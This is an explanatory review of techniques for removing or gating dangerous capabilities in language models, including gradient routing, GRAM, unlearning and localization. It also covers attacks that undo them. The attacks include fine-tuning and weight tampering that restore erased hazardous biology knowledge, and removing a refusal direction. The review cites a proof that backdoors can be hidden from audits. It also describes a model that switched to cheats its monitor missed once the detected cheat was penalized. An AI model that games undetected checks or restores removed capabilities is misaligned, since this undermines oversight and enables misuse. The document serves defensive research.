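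Cryptographers already wanted a replacement for the pairing, because a quantum computer would break DLIN in polynomial time. Lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions, are one candidate. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for an unstructured lattice problem called learning with errors. It takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where n measures the size of the problem. This is still close to exponential, because ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million. These 2026 results would have done little to weaken the security of an iO scheme based on unstructured lattices.

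None of this has made obfuscation practical. In *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) calls the running time of the provable schemes "literally galactic". He puts it above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level, usually 100 or 120. At λ = 100, that is 10²⁰. Even without obfuscation, a language model with 800 million weights performs hundreds of millions of multiplications for each word it produces.

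Faster schemes offer less assurance of security. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes Diamond iO, which is far faster but relies on less tested lattice assumptions and is "still infeasible today". *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small parts for equivalent ones. Its security doesn't reduce to any well-studied problem. Its designers hope that attack and repair, sped up by AI, will make it trustworthy, as decades of attacks did for ordinary ciphers. Vitalik calls this a "wild and risky bet" given the record of white-box cryptography.

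Witness encryption, which iO would provide as a special case, may be closer to practical use. It locks a message so that anyone who can solve a stated puzzle can open it. Torpey (2026), in *Stanford Professor’s Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous*, reports on a November preprint that describes a version fast enough for an ordinary laptop. However, witness encryption protects a message, and a model has to keep running while it is protected.

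### Programs that do keep a secret

The simplest program that can hide something from its holder is a password check. It computes a point function, which returns 1 on a single input, a, and 0 on every other. A naive version stores a in its code. The obfuscated version stores H(a) instead, where H is a one-way function, and compares it with H(x) for each input x. An attacker who reads the code sees both H and H(a), but still has to guess values of x and test them, which anyone with black-box access could do.

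According to Saxena and Wyseur, Lynn and colleagues proved such a scheme secure in an idealized model of H, and Wee later did so without the idealization. The secret has to be unpredictable, like a random 128-bit string, because an attacker can find an English word by trying every word in the dictionary.

The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so even the exact place in the code where the comparison happens can be public. But it protects only the secret value *a*. If a developer puts a password check in front of the Lisp module, so that the right password changes the switch from 0 to 1, an attacker with the weights can't find the password but can set the switch to 1 directly.

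To protect the module as well, the developer has to make its contents unreadable without the password. Canetti and Dakdouk extended point functions to programs that return a whole message, rather than a 1, on the right input. They called the application a digital locker. Finding the locker in the file doesn't help anyone open it. Likewise, a developer who encrypts a module can publish its location without helping anyone read it.

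Capabilities don't have this protection by default, so a developer who wants a secret input has to add one. An ordinary language model will write Lisp in response to many everyday requests, and an attacker can guess any of them.

### Chips with a missing piece

Chip designers have tried both guarding a function and removing part of it. Many rely on outside factories, which could copy a design or sell extra chips without permission. Logic locking adds gates and a secret key to the circuit, so a chip works properly only after the designer has loaded the key. A dishonest factory is in much the same position as an attacker with a model's weights, because it has the complete circuit plan and can also buy a finished chip and observe how it behaves.

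In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed that software for solving logic puzzles could find the key in most of the schemes then known. The software looks for inputs on which candidate keys give different outputs. Running one of these inputs on the purchased chip gives the correct output, which could rule out many keys at once.

Designers responded by adding protective blocks that behaved like point functions. A wrong key now spoiled the output on only one input or a handful, so each query eliminated hardly any keys. Attackers then removed the block instead of searching for the key. The block was easy to recognize because it was a distinct piece of circuitry whose signal to the rest of the chip almost never changed. Removing it left the original circuit working.

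From 2017, designers used stripped-functionality logic locking, which removes part of the function from the main circuit. The circuit then gives wrong answers on certain secret inputs, and a separate unit corrects them when it has the key. An attacker who cuts out that unit gets a faulty chip. But in 2019, Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan showed that the parts of the faulty circuit that recognized the secret inputs could often still be identified after design software had rearranged the circuit. Analyzing those parts could reveal the key, in many cases without a working chip for comparison.

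The protective blocks failed because the whole function was still there behind them, and a gated module fails for the same reason. The stripped circuits are closer to a model whose deleted module left traces elsewhere, although an attacker with the weights can also retrain what is missing, which a chip factory can't do. Attackers on locked chips did not know in advance where the block was in a given circuit, but they knew from published designs what to look for, which was enough to automate the search. A published standard for AI models could help attackers in a similar way even if it described only the form of a protected module and let each developer choose its location.

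### What an audit can rule out

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a neural network can hide some behaviors in it that no efficient test will detect. In certain kinds of network, even efficient tests that read every weight will miss them. So an auditor who searches a finished model and finds nothing can't rule out that a dishonest developer hid something there.

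The theorem is about deliberate concealment, so it gives no reason to think that an auditor would have trouble finding what is left of a capability that a well-meaning developer tried to remove but didn't remove completely. Access to the weights is still useful, since Barak and colleagues proved that code can reveal things that no feasible number of queries would. But an auditor who doesn't trust the developer also needs evidence of how the developer trained the model.

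## What happens when training gives a capability a known place?

A developer who controls training can choose in advance which weights will learn a capability and erase those weights before release, instead of hiding the capability inside a finished model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique. Tests of two later versions, selective gradient masking and GRAM, measured how hard the capability is to restore afterward.

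### Choosing which weights learn

When a model predicts the next word badly, the training process calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how a small change to that weight would affect the error. Ordinary training then moves each weight w in the direction that reduces the error:

w_new = w − ηg,

where g is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask m, which the developer sets for each piece of text and each part of the model:

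w_new = w − ηmg.

Training on a text updates the weight as usual if m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if m is 0, though the weight is used in the prediction either way.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a single word. They trained a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the middle layers learn only through one of the many numbers that layers pass to one another. After training, that number was most strongly associated with "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although they had restricted learning only for "California". Raising the number made the model write about California, and the researchers knew which number to raise because they had chosen where to put the concept.

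They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They chose 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and let the model learn them only through 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Erasing those units did too much damage, raising the model's prediction error by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model had been using them for much besides virology. The researchers repaired the model with a short round of general training and then retrained it on two virology documents. Its error was still 0.18 above the starting level on biology text but only 0.03 above it on general text. Some of the virology was gone, but retraining on only two documents is a weak test of whether it could be restored.

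The research agenda *Selective modularity* suggests limiting the damage by occasionally switching off the removable part during training, so that the other weights learn to work without it. It also warns that if the labels are wrong, this may cause the remaining weights to learn the harmful material.

### Selective gradient masking step by step

Shilov and colleagues included this practice in selective gradient masking, which they tested by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

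They began by reserving one attention head and 64 hidden units in each block for biology, about 2 percent of the block's weights. All the other weights, including those that represent individual words, were for everything else.

The researchers then sorted the articles into three groups, each with its own training rule. Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens. The researchers randomly chose 10 percent of the other articles to treat as definitely not biology and left the rest unlabeled.

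| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the reserved weights |
| Labeled as not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The 2024 method masked the error signals passed backward through the model. Blocking a signal partway also changed what the other weights learned, and some updates from the unwanted text still got through. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated every gradient normally and discarded the ones they didn't want. The difference was large on Wikipedia, where a model trained with the older masks ended up about as good as a filtered model only 20 percent of the way through training.

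The newer masks did less damage to the model's other knowledge, but they still did some. After the erasure, the model predicted text on culture, history and geography about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less computing power. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology, it matched an ordinary model trained with 38 percent less. For those overlapping subjects, the figure was 7 percent with a filter that removed only biology articles and 67 percent with one that removed the neighboring subjects as well.

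### How unlabeled text settles in the same place

Some unlabeled text contains biology. A biography of a naturalist, for instance, may explain quite a lot of it. All weights can learn from unlabeled text, so one might expect this biology to spread through the whole model.

Even when some text on a topic is unlabeled, much of the capability apparently stays out of the weights that aren't reserved for it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that labeled text builds features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole topic. When the model later reads unlabeled text on that topic, those features are already active and improve the prediction. This leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less about the topic. The explanation requires the reserved weights to be switched on while the model reads unlabeled text. The researchers found no absorption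 in DEMix, an older design in which each topic has its own sub-network and only one runs at a time.

Because of absorption, gradient routing can be useful when a developer has labeled only some of the harmful text. If the labels are complete, leaving that text out of training works well. In a test with children's stories about trees and forests, Cloud and colleagues found that the filtered model resisted retraining best when they had labeled every such story. But when some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 of the stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

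Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the masks. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, after deliberately leaving some of it unlabeled. In one run with 64 million weights, the model read 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the erasure, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

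965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 percent. A filter's leakage is 100 percent by this definition, because a model learns normally from any text that the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although all of these models are tiny.

The cause is less certain than the effect. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as the absorption account predicts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* did not find a strong separation of this kind in its exploratory tests and calls its evidence for absorption weak. The number of reserved weights may also matter. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that if there are too few to hold the knowledge, the model has to store some of it elsewhere.

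Another weakness is that the researchers removed the Spanish labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, so the reserved weights might never learn features that match that text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested this kind of blind spot with cheating instead of knowledge. A model with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one. When the researchers penalized the detected cheat, the model learned to use an undetected one on about 26 percent of attempts. When they instead routed the flagged attempts into a removable module and deleted the module, nearly all cheating stopped.

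This result doesn't demonstrate absorption, because the undetected cheats never became common during the routed training, where the detected cheat already earned full marks. In some tests on much smaller models, the undetected cheats did keep occurring during training, and across those tests routing reduced cheating more than any other method the researchers tried. But according to the paper, routing can fail if what the module learns from detected cheats doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

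### Relearning biology after the erasure

Shilov and colleagues used the retraining test described earlier, with an equal mix of biology and other text, to check whether the biology knowledge was really gone. The erased model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million for the filtered models and 13 million after RMU. The ordinary model had learned from about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much biology text to restore the erased knowledge, or about a tenth as much after RMU.

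The erased model was slightly worse in general, which could also have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was no better than the erased model's. The erased model then took about as long to relearn as the one with only biology articles filtered out. Its error on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that the erasure had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. So the test supports the claim that erasure was about as hard to undo as filtering, but not that it was harder.

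The reserved weights also never held a full knowledge of biology, because the masks that kept biology out of the other weights made it hard to learn. Even before the erasure, the model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less computing power. When Shilov and colleagues loosened the masks, that gap shrank to 30 percent, but the erasure then removed less. After the erasure, the gap was 88 percent for the looser version, compared with 99 percent for the strict version and about 95 percent for filtering. The figure of 92 million tokens applies to the strict version. A developer who also wants to offer trusted users a good biology model would need something closer to the looser version.

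### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce that second version too. The earlier Lisp example used this design. Each layer has a core block made of the existing units and switchable side modules made of new units.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability that the developer chooses. On general text, the core always learns, and training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module and lets it learn too, so that the core works well with or without modules.

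In the main 800-million-weight runs, the core learned from about half of the specialist batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simpler case in which the general weights stay frozen throughout. If the core also learns from virology text, the capability is not located entirely in the module.

The researchers needed a measure that they could compare across topics and model sizes. Raw prediction error is misleading because a model makes its early improvements cheaply and its later ones at great expense. They therefore converted error into training time. Let L(s) be the error of an ordinary model after s steps of training on all the data, and let L⁻¹(ℓ) be the number of steps it needs to reach error ℓ. The compute ratio of another model is then

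CR = L⁻¹(that model's error) / L⁻¹(the ordinary model's final error).

The compute ratio comes from a curve of the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), fitted to about 100 measurements of the ordinary model's error during training. The curve is easy to invert, so a model's error can be converted into the step at which the ordinary model had the same error. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If a model with its virology module deleted predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, its compute ratio is 0.6. That doesn't mean it has 60 percent of the skill, because even a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores well above zero, as the one trained without deadline stories did.

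These ratios again show the trade-off between isolation and usefulness. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers varied how often the core learned from the specialist topics, from never to always. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on deleted topics, which means worse removal, and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics they kept.

The table below shows the small model's results with an intermediate setting. The last column shows the ratio after the researchers retrained each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

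| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Post-hoc unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The 800-million-weight models showed the same pattern with more realistic training data. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM with modules deleted came close to the performance of separately trained filtered models on the general text and the removed topics. It also resisted retraining about as well as they did, whereas retraining reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt.

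Roland and colleagues found that a simpler method did about as well as GRAM here. They trained a model on filtered data and then gave it a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each specialist topic. Each adapter also has a known location, and since the developer trains it after the main model, the core is never trained on the specialist text. But GRAM's virology performance held steady when all four modules were on, whereas combining four adapters made the model worse on every topic. GRAM also handled missing labels better.

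The researchers tested missing labels in a model with 400 million weights by removing half of the labels at random. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabeled text as general text. GRAM switched on every module for that text and updated all the weights. With the modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the specialist topics, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers had to make the modules much smaller than in the main test to get good results.

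### Switching a module on and relearning a deleted one

GRAM also allows a direct comparison between a gated and a deleted module, because the developer can leave a module in the file or take it out. Roland and colleagues replaced the on-off switch in their 800-million-weight models with a setting that could vary from 0 to 1. As they raised it, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, nearly the level of the ordinary model, without any further training. Performance on general text didn't change.

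After a deletion, the same researchers had to retrain the model. They used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens for each topic, about half a million tokens, or 1.3 percent of what the full model had read on that topic. They trained on this sample for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. The retrained model recovered only about as much as a filtered model did. In the small model trained on stories, switching the modules on gave a ratio of 0.95 on the relevant topics, while deletion and retraining gave only 0.86.

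Knowing the location therefore helps an attacker by very different amounts in the two cases. S is the effort an attacker saves by being told the location. If the module is gated, an informed attacker needs almost no effort, so S is roughly the effort needed to find the switch. Publishing a gated module's location removes nearly all of its protection, but this does little harm if the switch was already easy to find. In GRAM, the modules are separate parts of each layer, and four of them allow only 16 combinations of on and off.

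An attacker who knows where a deleted module was still has to retrain the model. In the masked Wikipedia model, the weights at that location are all zeros. In GRAM, the location may no longer exist, because the modules are extra units that a developer can remove, leaving a core the same size as an ordinary model's. Knowing the location might still help if an attacker could relearn the topic faster by training particular weights. These tests don't show whether it would, because the retraining in the Wikipedia test did not use the location, and the 800-million-weight test compared ways of removing a capability rather than attackers with different information.

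Deleting a module protects only the copies it was deleted from. Roland and colleagues suggest removing dual-use modules before an open-weight release, but a developer who also serves trusted users has to keep a complete version. Anthropic, for example, describes leaving a module in place for a vetted biosecurity laboratory. A thief who stole the complete version would have a gated model with every specialist capability in one file.

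### Larger models against the same small budget

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, to see whether GRAM worked beyond small models. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, kept virology and removed the other three topics. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed topics fell, and retraining restored less of what the models had lost.

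Part of this trend comes from how the researchers set up the attack. The recovery budget stayed at half a million tokens per topic while the training text grew about a hundredfold. That budget was about 22 percent of the smallest full model's training text on a topic, but only 0.2 percent of the largest's. The researchers say retraining should recover less for this reason. They also expect even filtered models to recover partly if the attacker has much more data or computing power. The results therefore don't show that a larger model would resist recovery for longer if the attacker's budget grew with the model.

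Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed topics in absolute terms. The ratio falls because the larger models are further behind ordinary models of the same size. The absolute level matters more for misuse, since a person who wants help with a dangerous task cares how good the help is.

The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model was also unusually good at virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined updates during training. Even this model is small by current standards. The 32-billion-weight experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* fine-tuned an existing model to keep it from learning to cheat. That experiment didn't remove knowledge the model had acquired in its original training.

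### Other limits and objections

All the main results for masking and GRAM are based on how well a model predicts text. The average error could rise because a few words became almost impossible to predict while the rest stayed easy. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that erasure had raised the error across many biology words. But predicting the text of papers is different from carrying out a laboratory task, and the researchers said their models were too small for meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

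Some topics may be impossible to separate. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They argue that routing could help by isolating a narrower set of capabilities than a filter would have to remove, but they accept that removing one skill may unavoidably harm others. Anthropic calls this entanglement a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM. A capability that depends on general knowledge in the core is not located entirely in any module, so deleting its module removes only the specialized part.

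It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the rest of a normal development process. Roland and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning a model to follow instructions would reinforce or erode it. The experiments on cheating show that routing can work during this later training, but those researchers added new modules to an existing model, so they didn't test whether modules from the original training would stay separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

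Another objection is that users can supply the missing information themselves. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge or learn it as they went. Someone replied that a company running a closed model could watch for virology material in what users paste in, and that a model that first has to read millions of tokens of virology needs more computing power than one that already knows the subject. Only the second point applies to open-weight models, because nobody monitors a private copy. How much more computing power is needed depends on how much the model has to read, and a capable model with good general biology knowledge might not need to read very much. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness and recommend it as one of several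 layers of defense.

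## Does an attacker need to be told where a suppressed capability is?

Unlike gradient masking, post-hoc unlearning doesn't assign a capability to a specific location in the model, so even the developer may not know where any remaining part of it is after the edit. Attackers can often restore the capability anyway, because retraining doesn't require knowing where it is.

### Restoration without a location

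Eight examples undid at least half of the effect of Proud and Fram's one-layer Perl edits. A wider edit might have been harder to undo, but it was much harder to control. When they edited all 36 layers of the same model, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly at first, then fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps. They counted an edit as clean if Perl performance dropped far enough while performance on Python, Bash (another scripting language) and general text stayed within set limits. One-layer edits were clean in all five runs, while edits to three or more layers were clean in at most two of five. In a separate trial with five new all-layer runs, three damaged Bash before removing enough Perl.

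Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. Proud and Fram also used RMU to remove geography facts. After the deepest edits, the models preferred the true completion of a sentence for only 47 to 60 percent of the facts. But when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the true answer got the highest probability of "yes" for every fact. These edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed.

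In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and then tried 11 attacks. Five of the attacks changed only the input, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

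| Model | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting looked almost unbreakable in tests that changed only the model's inputs. But the fine-tuning attacks, which used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, restored more than 30 percentage points of the score for every method that had left the model otherwise useful. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points.

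TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model's text was often not fluent, so its resistance is not very impressive. All these results come from versions of one Llama model, and other models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks in a common test suite.

Recovery also depends on the attacker's data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, removed a set of paper abstracts and computer code from a model with 6 billion weights, then retrained it once on the same material. For two of the methods they highlight, the model's accuracy on that material was 78.9 percent before the removal and about 77 percent after retraining. Retraining on related or unrelated text also raised accuracy, but more slowly. An attacker without the original material may therefore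 need more data, but not a description of where the knowledge was.

Xu and colleagues sometimes couldn't reverse the loss by retraining on only as much data as they had removed. This happened when they applied many removal requests in a row with aggressive settings, which usually ruined the model's other abilities too. They also report one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting without that damage, so retraining on a small amount of data doesn't always succeed.

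Such small budgets are easy to mismeasure. Proud and Fram trained with 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly release weights in a less precise 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.0123, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost when the file is saved. In one test, the researchers retrained all the weights of an edited Perl model on eight examples. With the gentlest training they tried, 82 percent of the regained ability disappeared when they ran the model in 16-bit form.

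Rounding is not a defense, because stronger training kept almost all of the recovery. But a tester who tried only weak attacks could wrongly conclude that a model resists tampering. Rounding can also undo some of the developer's unlearning. In early Perl runs, unlearning reduced the likelihood of correct Perl answers 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the models the researchers had been training as in the saved copies. A developer therefore has to test the exact file that others will download.

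### Why retraining finds the weights by itself

Retraining works without a map because the gradients show at every step which changes would reduce the error on the attacker's examples. If each of the model's n weights changes by −ηg, as in the ordinary update described earlier, then for a small step the error falls by approximately

η(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_n²).

Suppose a model has three weights, with gradients of 3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares are 9, 0.04 and 0.01, so more than 99 percent of the improvement comes from the first weight. The attacker doesn't need to know that this weight matters, because ordinary training changes it the most, as it has the largest gradient.

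An informed attacker could update only the weights at the known location. The improvement would then be the same sum with some terms left out, so it could not be larger. Knowing the location therefore doesn't reduce the error on the training examples any faster on the first small step. It might still save computing power, or help the model do better on new questions after training on only a few examples. The formula doesn't measure either effect, and it becomes less accurate as the steps get larger.

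Retraining may also have less to repair than you would expect from the test scores. According to Xu and colleagues, small changes near a model's output can make it fail a test even though its internal features are intact. The attacker then has to reconnect the knowledge to the answer, but doesn't have to teach the knowledge again. Che and colleagues found that three patterns explained 89 percent of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, and took this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

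An experiment on refusal shows how a defense built around one known place can fail against an attack that ignores it. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single internal direction, and an attacker can stop the model from refusing by removing it. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing when the direction was blocked, and gave three others ordinary refusal training. When they attacked the direction, the specially trained models still refused 89 to nearly 100 percent of the time, while the others stopped refusing altogether. Ordinary fine-tuning then broke refusal in all six models at eight steps. That was the smallest budget they measured, so the special training may have helped against smaller ones.

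### Can anyone find the place afterward?

Researchers have tried for years to work out where a finished model keeps a particular fact. One widely used method is causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign a probability of 92.3 percent to "Seattle". The researcher then adds noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.1 percent. Next, the researcher runs the noisy version again but restores the internal activity at one point in the model, or at a few neighboring layers, to what it was in the clean run. The tracing effect is

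p(Seattle, with noise and restored activity) − p(Seattle, with noise only).

A large effect suggests that the restored activity carries the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing helps locate the best place to edit. They took 652 facts stored in a model with 6 billion weights and tried to overwrite each one at different layers. If the facts were where tracing placed them, edits there should have worked best.

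Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8 percent. Editing worked well at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative for an edit they had designed to resemble the tracing procedure, but even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

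This early study concerned overwriting single facts rather than restoring a skill, but it shows that someone can change what a model says about a fact without editing the place where the fact appears to be. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning in 2025. According to Das and Roy's summary in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), they found that the weights a localization method links to some knowledge are not necessarily the only ones that can be edited to remove it.

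In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) responded that the type of location matters. Causal tracing identifies parts of the model that affect its output, but these parts may only turn stored knowledge into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the earlier layers where the model seems to retrieve a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They made models give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained the models on the correct sport for half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half.

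Retraining recovered as much as 63 percent of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. In the tracing-guided models, a simple classifier could still identify the correct sport from the early layers almost every time. This is good evidence that editing the right place can make a removal last longer. However, the relearning comparison worked for only one of the tasks, because in the others the information was either too easy or too hard to recover regardless of where the researchers had edited. The retraining covered the whole model and didn't use the lookup location.

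Proud and Fram tested four newer ways to find a location and edit there.

| Method | Model and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, which splits the weights into components | 67 million weights, 34 facts | Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged related facts or general text |
| tPD, which looks for components tied to a chosen topic | 1.7 billion weights, film directors | Accuracy fell from 90 percent to 66–70 percent before related film facts suffered |
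| PISCES, which edits internal features linked to a concept | 2 billion weights, Harry Potter and Ireland | The edits resisted restoration better than RMU, but so did several edits to random features |
| Resetting the entries for particular names in the model's vocabulary | 67 million weights, 27 facts | Recall fell to 6 percent, but entries from another model restored most of it |

The PISCES result shows why these tests need a control. Several random edits also resisted restoration, so PISCES's resistance may come from the editing technique rather than from finding the right features. The cause is still uncertain because the random controls were incomplete and had removed less knowledge to begin with.

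In the film test, deleting the located components worked better than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another. But RMU, which did not use a location, lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, compared with 20 to 24 for tPD. The researchers hadn't checked whether RMU did unacceptable damage at that depth, so this doesn't prove that RMU was better. They skipped the recovery test for tPD because their attack couldn't restore even half of what RMU had removed, so a failure against tPD would have shown little.

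Overall, Proud and Fram found no clear advantage in locating a capability first, and they suggest assigning a place during training instead.

### A more favorable result for localization

Das and Roy reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same month. With their method, LOCUS, they try to find the parts of a model that cause it to answer hazardous questions correctly, and edit only those parts. They tested it on biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge in three models with up to 8 billion weights.

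To find the location, they paired each hazardous question x_h with a harmless question x_b on the same topic and in a similar form. For each part of the model, they then swapped the internal activity between the two. The part's causal score is

C = [s(x_h) − s(x_h, with harmless activity)] + β[s(x_b, with hazardous activity) − s(x_b)],

where s measures how strongly the model favors the correct answer and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term shows how much the model loses without that part's hazardous activity. The second shows how much of the capability this activity produces when the researchers insert it into the harmless case. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any one question.

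The highest-scoring 20 percent of the parts accounted for 47 to 58 percent of the total effect, depending on the model, and the top 40 percent accounted for 70 to 79 percent. The capabilities were concentrated, since an even spread would have given 20 and 40 percent, but around half of the effect still came from the other 80 percent of the parts. Das and Roy describe this as a distributed tail rather than a strictly local circuit.

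Even this rough location was useful for editing. In the 8-billion-weight model, changing 1 percent of the weights reduced the average score on the hazardous questions from 62.1 to 41.2 percent and kept 96.1 percent of general performance. Changing 5 percent reduced the score only slightly more, to 38.8 percent, and kept 91.8 percent of general performance.

The edits also took longer to undo. Das and Roy fine-tuned the edited models on 100 biology questions and measured their scores during training. The original 8-billion-weight model had scored 64.8 percent.

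| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |
| Representation-based unlearning | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Unlearning across all weights | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |

After 25 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about a quarter of what it had lost, compared with 85 percent for the model edited across all its weights. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about three-quarters. This protection was modest, given how few questions and steps the attack used.

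It isn't clear how much of this delay came from choosing the right place, because LOCUS differs from the other methods in how it edits as well as where. Das and Roy tested a version without the localization stage, and it did more damage to general performance for the same amount of forgetting. But that comparison didn't measure how fast an attacker could restore the capability. Proud and Fram's random-feature control shows why the difference between the forgetting trade-off and the speed of restoration matters.

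Das and Roy also found that after LOCUS, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity in the edited layers could identify the correct biology answers only about 31.5 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on 100 questions still restored most of the score. An attacker would therefore have succeeded by retraining the model without first locating the knowledge, even though searching those layers with such a classifier might have found little.

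### Facts planted in known weights

In all of these studies, researchers can't check whether a localization method has found the right place, because nobody knows where a finished model stores a capability. They can compare two methods, but both could be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *LACUNA* by using gradient masking to plant facts in weights they had chosen. They then tested whether unlearning methods changed those weights.

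The facts were personal details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and assigned each group 5 percent of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random with no overlap between groups. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on general text could change any weight. The researchers did this with two existing models, which had 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

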